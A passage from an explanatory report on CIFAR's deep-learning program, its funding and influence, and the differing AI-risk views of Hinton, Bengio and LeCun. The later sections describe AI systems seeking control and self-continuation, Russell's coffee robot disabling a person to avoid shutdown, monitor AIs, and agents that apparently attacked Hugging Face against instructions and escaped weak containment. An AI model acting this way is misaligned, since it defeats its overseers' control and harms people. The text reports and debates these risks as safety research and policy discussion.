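$$\text{expected citations} = e^{\beta_1 C + \beta_2 M + \beta_3 I + \text{other factors}}$$

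where *C* is 1 for papers that named only CIFAR-10, *M* is 1 for those that named it alongside other datasets, and *I* is 1 for those that named ImageNet. For scientific citations in the early years, β<sub>1</sub> was 0.701, and e<sup>0.701</sup> is about 2.02, so papers that named only CIFAR-10 got about 102% more citations than comparable papers that named neither dataset.

| Extra citations compared with papers naming neither dataset | Only CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
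|---|---|---|
| From other papers, 2010–2014 | 102% | 81% |
| From other papers, 2015–2022 | No clear difference | 47% |
| From patents, 2010–2014 | 197% | 161% |
| From patents, 2015–2022 | 47% (weak evidence) | No clear difference |

CIFAR-10 was clearly used in influential early work. The sample included fewer than 2,000 papers from before 2015, so the gaps between the two datasets in those years are too uncertain to show which was more important. The study also left out the 23 most-cited papers because they would have distorted the averages. Excluding them is statistically reasonable, but it removes the breakthroughs that the claim about CIFAR-10 is largely about.

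A larger problem is that good researchers may have chosen CIFAR-10, in which case it would appear in highly cited papers without having caused their success. Souza and colleagues call their study primarily descriptive. In a supplementary survey, 76% of respondents rated CIFAR-10 very or extremely important to deep learning, but everyone surveyed had published work that referred to the CIFAR datasets, and under 10% replied. Five of the seven people they interviewed had links to CIFAR, and Geuna, one of the study's three authors, belongs to another CIFAR program.

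The strongest evidence against the third claim comes from Schmidhuber's own laboratory, which was not part of the program. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained large networks with ordinary backpropagation on graphics processors, which made training more than 40 times faster. The networks beat every earlier result on MNIST, including those that used unsupervised pretraining. The researchers concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) reported another record, set by combining several networks, each trained on digits with a different correction for shape or slant.

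So by 2010 a group outside the program had shown that deep networks could work without the program's best-known technique, at least on digits. The rest of what AlexNet needed also came from outside the program. Fei-Fei Li and colleagues created ImageNet, paying online workers to label the pictures, and chip companies developed the graphics processors.

Still, it wasn't obvious to most researchers that they should combine these things. The ImageNet contest began in 2010, and the runner-up in 2012 still used hand-designed features. In its 2011 paper, the Swiss group cited research on unsupervised feature learning from LeCun's laboratory, so it had not worked in isolation. Without the program, deep learning would probably have arrived later, perhaps by a few years. A much longer delay is hard to believe, given how quickly computers and datasets were improving.

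CIFAR probably had more influence over where the breakthrough happened, because its earlier fellowship had helped to bring Hinton to Toronto.

### What grew out of the program's reputation

Companies quickly hired the program's members and their students. Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever went to Google in 2013, and Facebook hired LeCun the same year to run its new AI laboratory. Sutskever left Google in 2015 to help found OpenAI. Many of Hinton's other graduate students joined large technology firms, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia.

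Bengio stayed at the Université de Montréal and in 2016 co-founded Element AI, a startup meant to bring the new methods to other businesses. ServiceNow, an American software company, agreed to buy it in 2020. Canada had trained or attracted much of the talent behind deep learning, but foreign companies were making most of the money from it.

The federal government tried to keep more of that talent at home. In 2017 it announced the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, the world's first national AI strategy, and gave CIFAR $125 million to lead it. The money supported three institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. ISED reports that 93% of the funding went to the institutes. CIFAR kept the other 7% for administration, coordination and a program on AI's effects on society.

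This spending was very different from the research program's. It averaged about $16 million a year, and most of it went to Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which give researchers five years of funding for salaries and students. By March 2021 there were 105 chairs, of whom 55 were recruits and 50 were people the institutes wanted to retain. The number of students and postdoctoral researchers under the institutes' members rose from 504 to 1,431 in three years.

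Three-quarters of the chairs who answered ISED's survey had considered similar jobs abroad, so the money probably affected where some of them worked. People interviewed for the evaluation also said that researchers came because Bengio, Hinton and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, were in Canada. The strategy's contribution to the wider growth is harder to determine, because AI research and investment were growing rapidly in other countries too. The 2021 federal budget committed a further $443.8 million over ten years, about half of it for computing power and commercial uses of AI.

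In 2019 the program partnered with the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), a network started by leading AI researchers in Europe. Their first joint workshop, held online in June 2020, was about contact-tracing apps for COVID-19.

CIFAR has since begun working on AI safety. It runs a research program for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the federal government launched in November 2024. In March 2026 CIFAR announced more than $1 million in grants for "sociotechnical challenges in AI safety", meaning problems that involve people and institutions as well as software.

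### What other funders can learn

Giving a few outsiders a little money for a long time and letting them talk is probably not enough to produce a revival like that of deep learning. CIFAR ran 18 research programs between 2016 and 2021, with the same system of fellowships and meetings. Quantum Materials, for example, cost almost exactly as much as Learning in Machines & Brains, at about $5.5 million each, but none of the other programs has changed a major industry as deep learning has.

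Several of CIFAR's other programs have done well by ordinary scientific standards. Members of the Genetic Networks program helped map about a million interactions among 6,000 yeast genes, and ISED credits CIFAR's early support for quantum materials with helping Canada become a leader in that field. ISED also counted 20 Nobel Prizes among researchers affiliated with CIFAR. Prizes are a poor measure of its model, though, because CIFAR invites people who are already distinguished. Gilles Brassard and Charles Bennett, from CIFAR's quantum information community, won the 2025 Turing Award for research they began in the 1980s, before CIFAR's quantum information program started in 2002.

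CIFAR's first program took the same approach to AI in the 1980s, but neural networks still fell out of favor. A network of researchers couldn't make up for slow computers and small datasets, but the second program was in place when computers got faster and datasets grew.

Timing like that is hard to plan, which is an argument for funding many cheap programs for years. It also means a funder should judge this funding model by the cost of all the programs. Between 2016 and 2021, that was about 14 times what CIFAR spent directly on this one.

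A better test of the model would be to follow the groups that CIFAR turned down. The 2013 call for ideas alone would supply more than 270 of them.

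## Where Hinton, Bengio and LeCun stand on the risks of AI

Hinton and Bengio think AI could escape human control and might cause human extinction, but LeCun disagrees. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, calls LeCun the only one of the three who isn't deeply worried. CIFAR funds research on AI safety, but neither it nor the program appears to have taken a position on existential risk or endorsed any of the three researchers' personal views.

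### Hinton's argument from how brains learn

Hinton's worry about AI grew out of the program's founding question. He told the computer scientist Tom Mitchell that a school friend got him interested in that question in 1966 by suggesting that memories might be spread across the brain like the image in a hologram.

Backpropagation trains artificial networks well, but it's hard to see how a brain could use it. To find the error signal δ for one layer, the method passes the signal for the layer above back through the weights between them:

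$$\delta_l = \left(W_{l+1}^{\top}\,\delta_{l+1}\right) \odot f'(z_l)$$

Here *W* holds the weights, ⊤ means the calculation uses them in reverse, *f′* is the slope of each unit's function at its input *z*, and ⊙ multiplies unit by unit. A computer can use the same weights in both directions, but a connection between neurons mostly carries signals one way, so a brain would need a second set of connections that matched the first, even as it learned. The brain would also have to remember its earlier activity until the error signal arrived, while taking in new sights and sounds.

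Timothy Lillicrap, now one of the program's directors, proposed an answer to the matching problem. In *Random Synaptic Feedback Weights Support Error Backpropagation for Deep Learning*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) replaced the reversed weights with fixed random ones. As the network learns, its forward weights roughly align with the random feedback weights, and the error signal then points close enough to the right direction to be useful. On the MNIST digits, the method had an error rate of 2.1%, compared with 2.4% for backpropagation.

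It worked less well on harder tasks. Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), including Hinton and Lillicrap, found that it did far worse than backpropagation on ImageNet. How the brain solves the problem is still unknown.

Hinton had long assumed that making AI more like the brain would make it smarter. In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, he said he suddenly realized that digital models have something "much better than our brains". Thousands of identical copies of a model can each study different data and work out how their weights should change, then average the changes so that every copy benefits from what the others saw. People can't do this because each brain is wired differently, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another's.

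Hinton says copies of a model with a trillion weights exchange about a trillion bits each time they share, according to CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. A sentence carries about 100 bits, according to an unofficial summary of his January 2026 lecture at Queen's University, so one exchange carries as much information as ten billion sentences. Hinton's own figures for the gain in efficiency range from "millions of times" in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* to billions at Queen's.

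These figures measure how much data moves, not how much anyone learns. The copies' updates overlap a lot, and one good sentence can teach a person something that a model needs many examples to learn. Still, developers already use this advantage when they train a model on many chips at once. Hinton concluded in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023) that digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge.

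The argument also needs a premise about goals, because a machine that learns faster than people isn't necessarily dangerous. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), Hinton imagines telling an AI to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent one might decide to get rid of people. A smarter one would see that nobody meant that, but it might still take control, because control helps to get things done. Hinton adds that there are few cases of a less intelligent thing controlling a much more intelligent one.

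Hinton estimates a 10% to 20% risk that AI will cause human extinction within the next few decades. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called that figure "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. That is a good reason to take a 10% risk seriously, but it doesn't show that his estimate, which is a personal judgment, is correct.

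Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without worrying about the effect on the company. He now wants developers to prove that a model is safe before releasing it, as drug companies must, and he thinks there may be only one or two years to set this up, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese report on an October interview. That month he and Bengio also signed a letter with hundreds of other scientists, asking for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack.

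Hinton's longer-term idea is to give AI something like a maternal instinct. A baby can control its more intelligent mother because evolution made her care about it, and an AI that cared about people in the same way wouldn't want to stop caring. According to the Queen's summary, Hinton admitted that the proposal "is not very good". In October, he questioned whether the instinct would last in a system that can rewrite its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*.

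### Bengio's case against agents

Bengio changed his mind about the risks of AI after the release of ChatGPT, and by 2023 he was warning about them publicly. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he describes years of "motivated reasoning" in which he played down colleagues' concerns because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm.

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio's argument is mostly about how companies train their models. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals. Companies then use reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to make successful actions more likely. The result, he argues, is a system that looks for ways to reach its goals, including goals nobody wrote down, such as pleasing the people who rate its answers. Staying in operation and gaining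 control are useful for almost any goal, so a more capable system is more likely to find ways of doing both. Bengio presents this as a set of hypotheses, and says "seek" and "try" are shorthand and imply nothing about consciousness.

At a UN meeting in September 2026, Bengio said that serious risk requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that lets the system act (*Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum*, 2026). Most security work focuses on the environment, but Bengio would rather remove the misaligned goal.

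He calls the alternative Scientist AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The system would have no goals in the world. It would come up with theories that could explain the data and answer questions by weighing all of them. Asked whether an action would cause harm, it would calculate

$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{action, data}) = \sum_{\theta} P(\text{harm}\mid\text{action},\theta)\,P(\theta\mid\text{data})$$

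where each θ is a theory. Suppose one theory has a 90% chance of being right and puts the risk of harm at 1%, while another has a 10% chance and puts it at 50%. The combined risk is 5.9%. A guardrail that blocked anything above 2% would stop the action, even though the likelier theory calls it safe. The system could check an ordinary AI agent's actions this way before they happened.

There are two obvious problems. First, the system can't consider every theory in practice, so it has to approximate, and a clever agent might find actions for which the approximation is wrong. Second, anyone could turn a good predictor back into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some aim and then carrying out the answer. Better technology can't prevent this, which is partly why Bengio also wants regulation. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (2026) called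 for licensing of the most advanced AI, compulsory liability insurance, and proof of safety before both training and release.

Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. It started with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* (2026). The governments of Canada and Germany have since provided $300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). That is hundreds of times CIFAR's annual spending on the program. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reported that by July 2026 LawZero had published a formal safety case for using a non-agentic AI to monitor and block other models.

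Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a summit in Britain in November 2023. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. About a hundred experts contribute to the report, and it is not a statement of Bengio's own views. It sets out the evidence and where experts disagree, without recommending particular policies.

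### LeCun's case for a different kind of AI

LeCun thinks companies are building the wrong kind of system to reach general intelligence. In his view, language models don't understand the physical world, can't really reason or plan, and lack lasting memory.

Part of LeCun's argument is about data. In recent talks he has estimated that a large language model trains on about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second, so the child has also received about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes through sight. LeCun concludes that text alone can't be enough. The estimate shows how much children see, but much of what they see is repetitive, and people born blind also learn how the world works.

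LeCun has also argued that language models are bound to go wrong in long answers, because they produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, the chance that the answer is still on course after *n* tokens is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With an *e* of 1%, that is 37% after 100 tokens and almost zero after 1,000. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and permanent, and current models often correct their own mistakes.

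LeCun set out an alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Its central part is a world model, which predicts how a situation will change if the system takes a given action. To avoid predicting every leaf on every tree, it predicts a simplified description of the future and leaves out details that can't be known. (LeCun calls this a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.) The system then searches for the actions with the lowest total cost:

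$$\min_{a_1,\ldots,a_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[C_{\text{task}}(s_t) + C_{\text{guard}}(s_t)\right], \qquad s_t = F(s_{t-1},a_t)$$

*F* is the world model, *s* is the predicted situation and *a* is an action. The first cost is high when the task isn't done, and the second is high when the system breaks a safety rule, for example by moving a knife near a person. Designers would build this guardrail into the objective, and the system couldn't change it.

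LeCun's design would be easier to inspect than a language model, whose goals developers can influence only through training. But it would be safe only if the world model predicted the harm and the guardrail detected it, and its search for actions would tend to find cases where one of them failed. The design is also an agent with goals, which Bengio wants to avoid.

LeCun left Meta in late 2025. His new company, AMI Labs, has raised US$1.03 billion to build world models, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The article also reported that May 2026 preprints from LeCun's circle offered theoretical support for JEPA but showed that current models are brittle. At a conference in July, LeCun still called language models a dead end (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026).

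### The 2019 exchange

The disagreement predates ChatGPT. In September 2019 Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and LeCun published *Don't Fear the Terminator*, which argued that animals want to survive and dominate because of evolution, and that intelligent machines needn't have those drives. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected in a Facebook discussion that Bengio also joined. Ben Pace (2019) preserved the discussion in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence Between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

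Instrumental convergence is the claim that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off. Russell's example was a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for succeeding, and there is a chance *p* that a person switches it off first. Its expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it can disable them and does so. Whenever *p* is above zero, the robot therefore has a reason to disable the person, even without a survival instinct.

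LeCun answered that nobody sensible would build a powerful machine with such a crude objective. In the example, adding a penalty *c* for disabling people cuts the reward for doing so to 1 − *c*, and the robot leaves people alone if *c* is greater than *p*. LeCun argued that designers can keep adding terms like this as problems appear, much as societies use laws and education to shape people's behavior. He also argued that a second machine built only to stop a dangerous one would win if both had similar computing power.

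Russell's best reply was that designers would have to anticipate every harmful shortcut, and might not get a chance to correct a powerful machine afterward. Bengio largely sided with Russell and compared the problem to obeying the letter of a law while violating its spirit.

Russell and colleagues had already suggested a different solution in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which was to make the robot unsure what people want. Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being worth 1 to a person and a 40% chance of being worth −1. Acting without asking is worth 0.2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Letting the person decide is worth 0.6 on average, because the person will stop the action only if it is bad. The robot therefore has a reason to keep the off switch working, as long as it stays uncertain and the person usually decides correctly.

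In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and both sides have cited the attack in support of their views. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the test environments meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". Bengio told the Security Council that AI agents had acted "against instructions". Both can be right, since an agent can pursue the task it was given while ignoring the limits on how to do it. Better containment might have stopped the attack, as LeCun says. But the behavior he describes is close to that of Russell's coffee robot, and OpenAI's designers failed to rule out the shortcut.

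### Letters, papers and a bill

Since 2023 the three have had several chances to take sides in public:

| Document | What it proposed | Hinton | Bengio | LeCun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign; disagreed publicly |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treating extinction risk from AI as a global priority | Signed | Signed | Did not sign; disagreed publicly |
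| *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, *Science*, May 2024 | More safety research and stronger government oversight | Co-author | Lead author | Not an author |
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Safety plans and legal liability for developers of the largest models | Backed | Backed | Opposed |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |

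Hinton was still at Google when the pause letter came out, and later said he hadn't wanted to criticize the company publicly before leaving. The *Science* paper called for large technology companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics.

California's legislature passed the bill SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. LeCun had argued that governments should regulate uses of AI rather than research, and that the bill would discourage companies from releasing models openly. Bengio called the veto a disturbing sign of governments' apathy, according to the Bend Bulletin's *AI deceives to survive. Does anybody care?* (2025).

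### Three forecasts

Huang said in September 2026 that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong, and one of them clearly was. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. Hinton has conceded the mistake, according to a machine-written profile on CEOInterviews' *Dr. Geoffrey Hinton Talk* (2017). He had misunderstood how much else radiologists do, and hadn't allowed for demand for health care to grow as it became cheaper. AI did get much better at reading scans, so he was more wrong about the job than about the technology, which is a reason for caution about his forecasts of how AI will affect society.

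Bengio wrote in 2023 that human-level AI was probably 5 to 20 years away, down from his earlier estimate of 20 to 100 years. The new range runs from 2028 to 2043, so it's too early to judge. A range this wide is hard to get wrong, but if human-level AI arrived in 2027, even his revised estimate would have been too long.

LeCun's forecast failed fastest. In January 2022, he said on Lex Fridman's podcast that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He said even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would never learn this. By the end of that year, GPT-3.5, a text-only model, could answer questions about situations like this.

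LeCun could still be right that physical skills need a world model, since answering a question about a table is much easier than controlling a robot that has to move one. But his broader claim about reasoning and planning now looks weak. Hinton recently gave a GPT model an idea he'd had 30 years earlier for an algorithm. According to 虎嗅网, the model designed the experiments, ran the code and reported the results within minutes, work that used to take about a week.
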